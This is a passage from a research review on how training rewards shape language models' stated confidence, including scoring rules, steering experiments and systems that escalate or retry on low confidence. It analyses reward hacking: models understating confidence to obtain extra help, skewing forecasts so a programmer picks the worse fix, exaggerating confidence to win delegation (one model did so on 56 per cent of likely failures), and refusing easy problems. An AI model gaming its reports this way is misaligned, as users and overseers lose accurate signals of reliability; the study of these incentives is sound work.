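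This arrangement removes two of the incentives derived above. A correct answer receives the same reward whatever confidence the model states before it, so low stated confidence no longer makes failure the better-rewarded outcome or weakens the incentive to answer correctly. The stated confidence receives no reward for correctness, so the reward doesn't push it up merely because high numbers lead to correct answers.

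A small effect remains because each rollout contributes to the group's success rate, but it is negligible with eight rollouts. The table applies the conditions for the best report to the example with a slope of 0.2.

| Reward that reaches the confidence tokens | Best report | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier score on the model's own answer | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Correctness and squared error against a group of eight | 0.83 | 0.73 |
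| Brier score on the model's own answer | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Squared error against a group of eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |

CALIBER's pre-answer number is closest to the case in the second row. Its reward for post-answer confidence could push the report further, to about 0.89 if the second number contains no more information than the first. With the smaller model, however, this incentive applies only during the last 100 steps of training.

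Like decoupled approval, separate rewards leave the stated confidence in the text, so training can still reward low confidence that proves accurate because stating it made the model give up. As *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* notes, both objectives also still update shared parameters, so a change meant to improve the stated confidence can alter the answers.

Li and colleagues compared separate rewards with one combined reward, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Separate rewards gave a lower ECE on programming questions (0.15 against 0.23, with the same accuracy) and on factual questions (0.22 against 0.24). On mathematics the combined reward did better, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.12 and an accuracy of 52.8 per cent against 49.9. The exaggeration in the table should have made the combined reward's ECE worse on mathematics too. These models may have responded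 only weakly to the stated number, or the half-epoch of training may have been too short for the exaggeration to develop.

They also trained a model first on correctness alone and then on confidence alone. In the second stage, its responses became much shorter and it began to refuse easy problems. When asked for the number that makes two vectors parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

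A group target should largely prevent this, because one failed rollout barely changes the target and changes it equally for the whole group. One possible explanation is that low confidence and refusal occurred together in the same responses. On a question that the whole group failed, the lowest stated confidence would earn the highest reward, and if the reward were applied to every token, the update would also reinforce the refusal that followed.

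Ma and colleagues also separate the two rewards, but their model answers before stating its confidence. The stated confidence cannot affect the answer, so the separation only stops the calibration reward from influencing which answer the model chooses. When they removed the separation from their method, DCPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent and expected calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

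Damani and colleagues ran a similar check on the reward that had brought accuracy to zero. When they applied this reward only to the confidence and the written analysis before it, accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, with an ECE of 0.08. RLCR's single combined reward produced better calibration, with an ECE of 0.03. They suggest that learning both tasks together may help each one, and that a model already trained on correctness may be a poor starting point.

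DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the group's success rate and the correctness of the individual answer. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if the weights are equal and the group succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model that thinks its answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right then minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.875. DCPO still had a slightly lower average ECE than RLCR in tests by Ma and colleagues, so good measured calibration does not always require a proper rule.

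*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the group's success rate alone as the target for post-answer confidence. In its system, COREA, a small model answers and states its confidence, and a larger model takes over if that confidence is below a threshold. During training the label is the small model's own success, so the handover cannot affect it.

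The small model's accuracy was 56.6 per cent on problems like those in training, compared with 57.6 for correctness-only training, and it was slightly higher on other datasets. The weakness of this target is that it is the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so training rewards the model for judging the question and not the answer it has just written.

### The price of answering first

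The simplest way to keep a stated confidence from influencing the answer is to put it after the answer. This requires no new scoring rule and no knowledge of the response map. The model can also use its reasoning to set the confidence. In the smaller CALIBER model, on unfamiliar datasets, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points from the first statement to the second when the answer was right, and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong.

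The disadvantage of stating confidence after the answer is that the model has already done most of the computation by then. Li and colleagues found that on mathematics, RLCR needed about 840 tokens before its confidence was available, while CoCA needed about 10. A system that uses confidence to decide whether to attempt a problem, or which model should attempt it, needs the number early.

The remedy also works only if the number can't affect anything later in the response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a model that lists several answers, such as possible diagnoses for a patient, with a confidence after each. Each number comes too late to change its own answer, but it could affect the next one.

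Puri and colleagues' reward gives 1 for each right answer and subtracts the average Brier loss. With three answers, each Brier loss counts for a third. By the earlier calculation, a right answer then scores at least two thirds of a point more than a wrong one, so stating a low confidence gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly. But when only one answer can be right, they require the confidences to add up to at most 1. A model that states 90 per cent after its first answer can then give the others no more than 10 per cent between them, even if it finds a better answer later in the list.

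## Evidence that confidence shapes what a model does next

How much a reward distorts pre-answer confidence depends on the slope of the response map, which is how much a model's chance of being right changes when it has stated a different number. The experiments described below show that models have internal states that work like confidence, that changing these states changes whether a model answers, and that stated confidence partly reflects them. None of the experiments measures the slope, and whether the written number has any effect of its own is still unknown.

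If a model withholds its answer more often after stating low confidence, the written number may have caused this, because it was in the text when the model decided. Or an internal state may have caused both the low number and the decision, in which case writing a different number would not have changed the decision. Or the number may merely predict the decision, for example because hard questions tend to produce both. The response map has a slope only if the written number itself affects the decision.

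### Why a calibration plot doesn't give the slope

If a model gets an easy question right 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 30 per cent of the time, whatever confidence it states, its response map for each question is flat. But if it states 90 per cent on the easy question and 30 per cent on the hard one, the calibration plot looks like f(p) = p, the case where every report is self-fulfilling. Finding the slope of the response map requires varying the stated confidence while keeping the question the same.

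In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra context changed how often models checked their own work and raised the confidence they stated in the same partial solutions. The context may well have caused both changes, so the result does not show that higher confidence changed how often the models checked.

Stated confidence can also fail to predict behaviour. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models that answer questions about images often changed their answers under pressure, sometimes giving up a correct answer after three identical assertions that it was wrong. Yet no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 8 percentage points in any condition.

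### Stated confidence and later commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right and whether it later stands by that answer. In the first phase, the model answers a question. A separate prompt then shows it the question and its answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, another prompt shows it the question and answer again, and it must either give the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first-phase prompts don't mention this choice.

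Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered without reasoning first. Their questions came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA (a set of factual questions) and from the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode) answered questions from these sets and from two harder ones, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

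Kumaran measured prediction with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers have confidences of 90 and 70 per cent and two wrong ones have 80 and 40, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the ECE, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

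AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts the later decision, by comparing answers the model stood by with answers it withheld instead of right answers with wrong ones. Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap. For the models that answered without reasoning, the median gap was +0.13 on the ten-step confidence scale, with a range of +0.05 to +0.26 over the eight combinations of model and dataset. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median was +0.20, excluding one case in which Gemma 4 gave 100 almost every time. For the reasoning models, the median was +0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations.

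Kumaran also measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. For the models that did not reason, this output probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 on the ten-step scale. The median decision–truth gap for output probability was only +0.02.

A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the model withholds every answer below 50 per cent. Confidence then perfectly predicts whether the model will answer, but not whether the answer is right, because three in ten of the answers at 70 per cent are wrong.

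Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output probability could predict and tested what was left. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the model's evidence about the answer. That inference depends on how well the output probability measures the evidence, so it is weaker for the reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than the output probability did in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison.

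The most important detail for the response map is that the second prompt showed the model its answer but not its stated confidence, so the stated number could not have caused the decision. Kumaran does not claim that it did, and proposes that the report and the decision reflect a shared internal state.

The evidence for that state comes mainly from Gemma 4. It relies on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using activations from just after Gemma 4's answer, before any mention of withholding it, a probe predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options or its answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, respectively. Most of the information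 about the decision therefore appeared only once there was an answer to judge, so these results are weak evidence about confidence stated before answering.

### Changing the internal state

Probes show what information a model's activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Activation steering tests this by adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs. Kumaran took the average difference between Gemma 4's activations after high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding pattern for output probability. Adding the remainder in the low-confidence direction while the model was deciding whether to withhold an answer made it withhold more often. Steering in the high-confidence direction had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15 per cent of its answers without steering.

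An earlier experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives a better idea of how large such effects can be. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The researchers built the steering pattern from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it, then applied the pattern to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions without steering, 66.5 per cent under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

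The model correctly answered 59.2 per cent of the questions it attempted at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7 per cent at the high-confidence extreme. But it attempted far more questions when steered towards high confidence, so the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20 to about 50 per cent. Raising internal confidence therefore makes success more likely if abstentions count as failures, as they do under a plain correctness reward, but slightly less likely if abstentions are excluded. Developers need to choose between these scoring rules before they measure the response map.

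The steering pattern came from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may encode a general willingness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer. The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real ones, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. That split is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model picked whichever option had the highest probability, and so moving probability away from the abstain option is nearly the same as abstaining less.

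The same work shows that a model can act on confidence without writing it down. The researchers told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if the rating was above a given threshold. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent even when its output probability implied 80 per cent confidence. In all four models tested, stated confidence from a separate prompt also helped to predict abstention after the researchers controlled for output probability.

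### Where the stated number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that information about confidence was already present in Gemma 3 27B at the line break after its answer, before the model had read that it would have to give a rating. This is evidence against the idea that a model works out its confidence only when someone asks, in which case the question itself might create the state that guides later behaviour.

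Replacing the activations of the answer's words with averages dropped high confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, while restoring them at the next token had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

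Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model's processing of one token draws on earlier tokens. When they stopped the position that produces the confidence from attending to the line break, about 21 per cent of the stated numbers changed. Blocking attention to an irrelevant token changed about 10 per cent, and so did blocking direct attention to the question and answer. The model was therefore mostly retrieving a judgement it had already made. This result came from a very short prompt. With a longer one, blocking attention to the line break had no clear effect, possibly because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

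Activations at the line break explained 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures of the answer's output probability together explained 10 per cent. Steering the model at the point that produces the answer's first token did not change the confidence it stated afterwards.

These findings make it plausible that the model's stated confidence and its later behaviour have a common cause. After an answer, the stated number is a partial copy of a judgement the model has already formed, and later steps can use that judgement directly. The number could still affect those steps, for instance if it is rounded or wrong and the model relies on it instead of the original judgement. Before an answer, the model has no such judgement to copy, so its confidence must come from the question.

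### How much a model's own text can matter

A model's own earlier text can greatly change its later output. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, reason about and answer 200 problems from MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions. They then asked it several times to reason further and answer again, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in its context. The probability the model gave its answer rose almost to 1 after a single round, but its accuracy did not improve.

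Welch and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and it measured output probability, not stated confidence. It shows a self-fulfilling prediction about what the model will say next. Once an answer is in the text, the model is almost certain to repeat it, but that doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

In a larger test, Welch and colleagues edited the text directly. They took 3,900 responses in which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, and masked each mention. They then recalculated the probability of the same final answer and measured how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Masking the answers raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, while masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answers raised the score much less, from 0.12 to 0.20.

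Part of the apparent confidence therefore came from reading an answer already written down. But reasoning did not consistently inflate confidence when Welch and colleagues measured it by asking the model whether its answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes".

A written answer is also a much stronger cue than a written number, because it gives the model the exact words to repeat. *Not One Belief* (2026) tests different cues separately in a user's second message. When the message contained an answer, right or wrong, models often adopted it, and two of them usually copied it word for word. When the user only agreed with the model, wrong answers almost never became right. When the user only wrote "I think that's wrong", answers became unstable but moved in no particular direction. A stated confidence of 20 per cent resembles that last message, since it might make a model reconsider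 but doesn't indicate the right answer.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers paused agents at 240 points in their reasoning and inserted a sentence claiming that the agent's second-choice action was correct. This sometimes changed the agent's choice, but less often when the agent already gave its preferred action a high probability (a rank correlation of −0.42). Agents become both surer and harder to redirect as their reasoning goes on, and allowing for this reduced the correlation to −0.18. If stated confidence works similarly, it will have the most influence early in the reasoning and on questions where the model is undecided.

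### Asking for confidence first

The closest evidence on pre-answer confidence comes from Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They sampled ten answers to each problem in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and trained small models to state the share that were correct. The training loss covered only the confidence tokens, not the reasoning or the answer.

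When Llama-3.2-3B stated its confidence after answering, this training unexpectedly led it to check its own work in about 20 per cent of responses, up from under 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent. It checked most often, and wrote much longer responses, on problems where it then stated low confidence.

Despite the title, the stated number cannot have triggered the checking in that response, because the model gave the number last. The training changed how the model reasons, and harder problems led to both more checking and lower confidence. The content of the confidence labels also mattered. When Jang and colleagues assigned them at random, accuracy was 2.1 points lower and responses were about 49 tokens shorter.

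Jang and colleagues also moved the request for confidence to before the reasoning. Accuracy was then lower than the untrained model's. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed a penalty that kept the model's reasoning and answers close to those of the original model. They suggest that the model improves its calibration at the expense of its reasoning.

That explanation doesn't fit the loss very well. The labels came from answers sampled before training, so answering badly could not improve the match between the stated confidence and its label, as it could if the model were trained with a Brier reward on its own later answer. A simpler explanation is that training on the confidence tokens changed parameters that the model also uses for reasoning. The experiment shows that confidence-first training can damage accuracy, but it can't separate that damage from the effect of reading a particular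 confidence value.

Other tests compare prompts that ask for confidence with prompts that don't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, removed the request from their prompts for classification tasks and found no change in accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that their model lost three points on mathematics when it also had to state its confidence. The discrepancy may come from the tasks or the models. These tests measure the average effect of the request across all the confidence levels the model states, so the result could be zero even if stating high confidence helped and stating low confidence hurt.

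### An experiment that would measure the slope

None of these experiments varies only the confidence stated in a response and then measures accuracy. A simple way to do this would be to give the model a question, begin its response with a confidence of, say, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and let it continue with its reasoning and answer. After many responses to each question at each value, the share of correct answers at 70 per cent estimates f(0.7) for that question, and the change in accuracy between neighbouring values gives the slope. Recording the length of the reasoning, the amount of self-checking and the number of refusals would help explain any effect.

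The number of responses needed depends on the smallest slope that matters. A slope of 0.17, enough to cause a 5-point overstatement at 80 per cent confidence under the Brier score, would change accuracy by about 14 points between forced confidence values of 10 and 90. With accuracy near 70 per cent, that gap reaches twice its standard error after about 90 responses at each value. A slope of 0.02, which could distort the best-scoring report by at most 1 point, would require about 6,600 responses at each value.

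A few comparisons would rule out other explanations. Some responses should contain no number, like the answers collected in *Beyond Calibration*. Others should contain the same number with an irrelevant label, to check whether any unexpected text at the start disrupts the model. The stated confidence should also appear in the model's own response, not in the user's message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the same answer in these two positions and reports that models are overconfident in their own responses.

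Forcing a model to state a confidence it would not choose may reveal little about ordinary use. A model that always states 95 per cent on easy questions would never write 10 per cent, and may treat such a number as a mistake or a joke. Training depends on the slope near the numbers the model actually states, because policy-gradient updates use only those.

Researchers can estimate that part of the slope from ordinary samples, without forcing the model to state a particular number. This argument rests on how models generate text, not on an experiment. If the confidence comes first, the model's probabilities for each number depend only on the prompt. Whether a response to a given prompt begins with 70 or 90 per cent is then due to chance alone, like assignment in a randomised trial. Any gap in average accuracy between responses that begin with 70 and those that begin with 90 is therefore an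 effect of the number, because the model's internal state before the number was the same in both groups.

Confidence-first training already produces such data, since it samples several responses to every question. Researchers would have to compare responses within each question, because pooling questions would bring back the problem with the calibration plot. The method fails if the model nearly always states the same number, or if it writes anything before the number, since that text could affect both the number and the answer.

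Adding a randomly chosen confidence value to the prompt in Kumaran's second phase would test whether confidence stated after an answer affects what the model does next. If the model withheld its answer more often when the prompt showed 30 per cent than when it showed 90, the number would be affecting the decision directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) similarly varies whether a model can see its first answer when it receives advice and a chance to change its mind.

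A measured slope would give the expected distortion directly. If the slope at 90 per cent were 0.05, the best-scoring report would overstate accuracy by 2 points under the Brier score alone, and by 4.5 points if the same reward also included credit for correct answers. But an average over all questions could hide larger effects, because a low number might prompt useful checking on one question and make the model give up on another. Training could also change the slope by changing how the model responds to its own numbers, so a single measurement at the start would not be enough.

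## When people or software act on the stated confidence

Software that reads a model's stated confidence responds to it by design, though it is still unclear whether the model's own reasoning does. Low confidence can make a program withhold the answer, send the question to a stronger model, run more computation or call in a human reviewer. A person who reads it may also act differently. Acting on a forecast doesn't always affect the outcome, as when a farmer prepares for rain. But a program that responds to low confidence by getting a better answer does change the outcome if the score depends on the final answer.

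### A threshold at 60 per cent

Suppose a system gives a model extra reasoning whenever the model states a confidence below 60 per cent. On one question, the model is right 65 per cent of the time without the extra reasoning and 90 per cent with it, and training scores the stated confidence against whether the final answer is correct. The response map is then a step function, with f(p) equal to 0.90 for reports below 0.60 and 0.65 for all others.

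The only accurate report is 0.65, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. A report of 0.59 triggers the extra reasoning, and its expected loss is

(0.59 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.186.

This report is 31 points too low and still scores better, because answers that are right 90 per cent of the time are much easier to predict. Reporting 0.59 would still score better than reporting 0.65 if the extra reasoning raised accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent.

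If the extra reasoning raises accuracy to 90 per cent on every question, the model does best by stating 59 per cent on all questions it would ordinarily get right between 60 and 75 per cent of the time. Evaluators would find a cluster of answers at 59 per cent, nine in ten of them right, and no reports between 60 and 75. They might well conclude that the model was underconfident. Users would get better answers, but the operator would pay for computation on questions it had meant to exclude by setting the threshold.

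Now suppose accuracy without the extra reasoning is 0.55. A report of 0.55 triggers the reasoning, which raises accuracy to 0.90, while a report of 0.90 does not trigger it, so accuracy stays at 0.55. No report matches the accuracy that results from it, and 0.59 again scores best.

An accurate report can become possible again if many readers use different thresholds. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.80, accuracy falls smoothly from 0.90 to 0.55 as the report rises across that range, and a report of 0.67 matches the resulting accuracy. The best-scoring report, however, is 0.61, which leads to an accuracy of 0.71.

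Under the Brier score alone, a model has no reason to understate its confidence to get help if the threshold for receiving it is one half or lower. Once the model reports a confidence below one half, a correct answer scores worse than a wrong one, so help that improves its answers worsens its score. The model may therefore overstate its confidence to avoid help it needs. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the model's accuracy without extra reasoning is 0.45. Reporting 0.50 avoids the extra reasoning and gives an expected loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.49 triggers it and gives an expected loss of 0.258.

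Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, as Damani and colleagues do, reverses that preference but strengthens the incentive to understate. In the original example, reporting 0.59 instead of the accurate 0.65 raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.71.

### When low confidence means no answer

If the system withholds answers when the stated confidence is below the threshold, the model's incentive depends on how training treats the withheld answers. Suppose training counts them as failures and uses only the Brier score. If the model reports zero confidence, its answer is withheld and counted as a failure, so the report is perfectly accurate and has no loss, even on a question the model could have answered.

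Suppose instead that a withheld answer earns zero and any other answer earns the combined reward for correctness and calibration. A model with accuracy q that states a confidence of exactly 0.60 has an expected reward of 1.2q − 0.36, which is positive whenever q is above 0.30. It therefore does best to state 0.60 whenever q is between 0.30 and 0.60. The threshold was meant to block these answers, but it gives the model an incentive to overstate its confidence and so lets them through.

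### Scoring the first attempt

Both distortions disappear if the system records the model's first answer and scores the stated confidence against that answer, whatever happens next. In the original example, the first answer then has a 0.65 probability of being correct whatever confidence the model states, so stating 0.59 adds 0.0036 to the expected loss with no offsetting benefit. For the question with an ordinary accuracy of 0.55, a report of 0.55 is accurate again. This method requires grading withheld answers too, even though no user sees them.

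This works only if the first answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the model states its confidence before answering, the system has to let it finish an ordinary attempt regardless of the number. Even then, the number may affect the attempt through the model's own reasoning.

The confidence tokens must also receive no reward for the final answer. Otherwise, the model gains 0.25 in expected reward from the extra reasoning and loses only 0.0036 by misreporting its confidence. The separate rewards for confidence and answer described earlier would prevent this. A user who wants to know how reliable the final answer is needs a second confidence estimate, stated after the extra reasoning.

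### Advice about which approach to try

A system could also ask the model to estimate its chance of being right if it stops now and if it continues. Each forecast can be accurate if the report affects the outcome only through the choice between stopping and continuing. But Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring such forecasts can still reward misreporting, because only the chosen option produces an outcome to score.

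Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example. One option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes the first option, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.20 for the first option and 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the second option is correct, and the false forecast for the first can't be checked against an outcome because nobody tries that option.

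The log score has the same problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a more general result from Othman and Sandholm. If the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes alike can guarantee that the chosen option is the one they would prefer if they knew the truth.

A language model could face this problem when a programmer asks which of two ways to fix a bug is more likely to work. Suppose that rewriting a module would work half the time and a quick patch a quarter of the time. A model trained only to have a low Brier loss on the approach the programmer tries would do best to rate the rewrite at 20 per cent and the patch at 25, so that the programmer chooses the patch. Over 100 such bugs, the programmer would fix about 25 instead of 50. The model would still look well calibrated, since the patches it rated at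 25 per cent would work 25 per cent of the time. Only someone who sometimes tried the rewrite anyway would discover that the model had understated its chances.

The conflict arises when the better approach is less predictable. If the two approaches worked 80 and 40 per cent of the time, honest forecasts would lead to the better approach and the lower loss, 0.16 against 0.24. Rewarding success as well as accuracy, a simple decision scoring rule, removes the conflict in the original case. Under the combined reward, an honest forecast for the chosen approach earns q², which is 0.25 for the rewrite and 0.06 for the patch. Hudson instead proposes making several forecasters compete.

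### A model that gains from being chosen

The model may have a stake in the reader's decision that is unrelated to any score. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. The user does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and she learns how well it does only if she delegates.

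In the two-period game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user took every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation for honesty. An agent that expects to fail can also benefit from understating its confidence, because it avoids being given the task and so leaves no evidence. Arghal and colleagues find that understatement requires the user to believe that honest agents are a minority.

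They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any misreport came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this misreporting eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss (71 per cent) occurs because the reports omit information, so even a user who knew how the model reported could not recover it. The experiment shows that a model will follow such an incentive when it has one, but it did not measure how often deployed assistants have one.

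A strictly proper score does little to deter exaggeration when the true chance of success is just below the threshold at which users delegate. If that threshold is 60 per cent and the true chance is 50, stating 60 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so exaggerating is worthwhile whenever the benefit from delegation is greater than 0.01. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the benefit would have to exceed 0.16.

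### What current systems score

Many systems that act on a model's confidence train or check that confidence against the answer the model gave before anyone intervened. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) collects a small model's answers to training questions, labels each one "confident" if it is right and "unconfident" if it is wrong, and trains the model to produce these labels. The deployed system sends a question to a much larger model if the small model's probability for "confident" is below a threshold. The larger model's answers don't affect the labels, so the small model can't improve its training score by having questions sent to the larger one. COREA, the system of small and large models described earlier, has the same safeguard.

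*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) evaluates the two stages separately by having small and large models each score all 2,100 items from educational assessments, without showing the large model the small one's output. The researchers then calculate what would have happened at each confidence threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrects the model's confidence using a separate set of answers, then passes a question to a human if the corrected confidence is too low. It counts errors only on the questions left to the model, so human corrections can't make the model look better.

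These precautions matter because acting on confidence can greatly change the final result. In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a web-searching agent states its confidence after each answer and starts again if that confidence is below a threshold, up to a total of ten attempts. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, rose from 33.8 per cent with one attempt to 52.1 per cent with an average of 3.8 attempts. The agent retried only the questions on which its first stated confidence was low, so the whole gain must have come from those questions, and accuracy on them rose by more than 18 points.

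If developers trained the model's first stated confidence against the process's final answer, they would recreate the threshold example on a large scale. Ou and colleagues avoid this because they prompt for confidence rather than train it, and they set the threshold using questions the model attempted once.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that grade other models' answers. The system accepts a verdict from a cheap judge, JEV, if JEV assigns it a high enough probability, and otherwise sends the pair of answers to GPT-6. It uses this probability rather than a confidence written as text. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31 per cent of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the fee.

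The intervention can also lower accuracy. In *System Switch* (2026), fast decision models pass low-confidence decisions to a slower reasoning model. When they passed on half their decisions, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.82 for one fast model but fell from 0.86 to 0.83 for another, because the reasoning model was weaker than that model. In the second case, the response map has the opposite slope, since reporting low confidence lowers accuracy.

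A model's low chance of being right is not in itself a good reason to escalate a question to a stronger model, because the stronger model may fail too. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) therefore compares scores trained to predict whether the current model is right with scores trained to predict how much better the next model would do. It leaves out confidence that models state after answering, because asking for it takes an extra call, which adds to the cost that escalation is meant to reduce.

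Agents that work through many steps come closest to the risky arrangement, in which confidence is stated before the scored outcome occurs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains step-by-step confidence against a task's final outcome. The confidence is meant to help a controller decide whether to continue, check or hand over to a human. One version trains on recorded attempts, whose results a new confidence estimate can't change, and the other trains on the agent's own live attempts.

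Neither version includes a hand-over during training, so the number estimates the agent's chance of finishing alone, which a human needs to know when deciding whether to step in. After live training in a simulated household, 56 to 66 per cent of the tenth of early steps with the highest stated confidence belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49 per cent before. If developers later trained the agent with human rescues and counted rescued tasks as successes, the agent would start to earn credit for the rescue when it stated low confidence.

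In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches the web, then gives its answer and confidence together, and training scores that answer. The stated confidence therefore cannot have prompted the search, but it can still be badly wrong. In the pilot study, a 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence in wrong answers to HotpotQA questions was 0.86 without search and 0.97 after training with search. On mathematics problems, running code lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.97 to 0.89.

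### Stopping early and declining to answer

Confidence can also determine how long a model reasons. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) tests ways to end reasoning early, including asking the model for its confidence while it is still thinking. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and recorded the answer it would have given. Continuing helped most when confidence was low and made little difference on average when it was high, as the threshold example assumes. Yet after first reaching 95 per cent confidence, the model typically wrote about 1,800 more tokens.

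Hosseini and colleagues then trained models to state their confidence in their answer so far. The target was the probability the model itself gave that answer, so the score used neither the correct answer nor the final result. Across four models, training shortened the reasoning by an average of 10 to 19 per cent, with little change in accuracy. No program stopped the models early, and they did not write confidence values in their reasoning, so the reduction came from changes inside the models and not from people or software acting on stated confidence.

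Sometimes the model makes the decision itself. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models saw their own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. Some, such as GPT-5-mini, were equally likely to act or escalate when their accuracy was about 54 per cent, while for others this happened only above 91 per cent. A reported confidence of 70 per cent could therefore lead one system to act and another to escalate, so their response maps would differ.

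Training can make this threshold explicit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives a model a target confidence and trains it to abstain when its confidence is below the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent. The model decides whether to answer instead of stating its confidence as a number, so it has no separate report to distort.

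### Forecasts of public events

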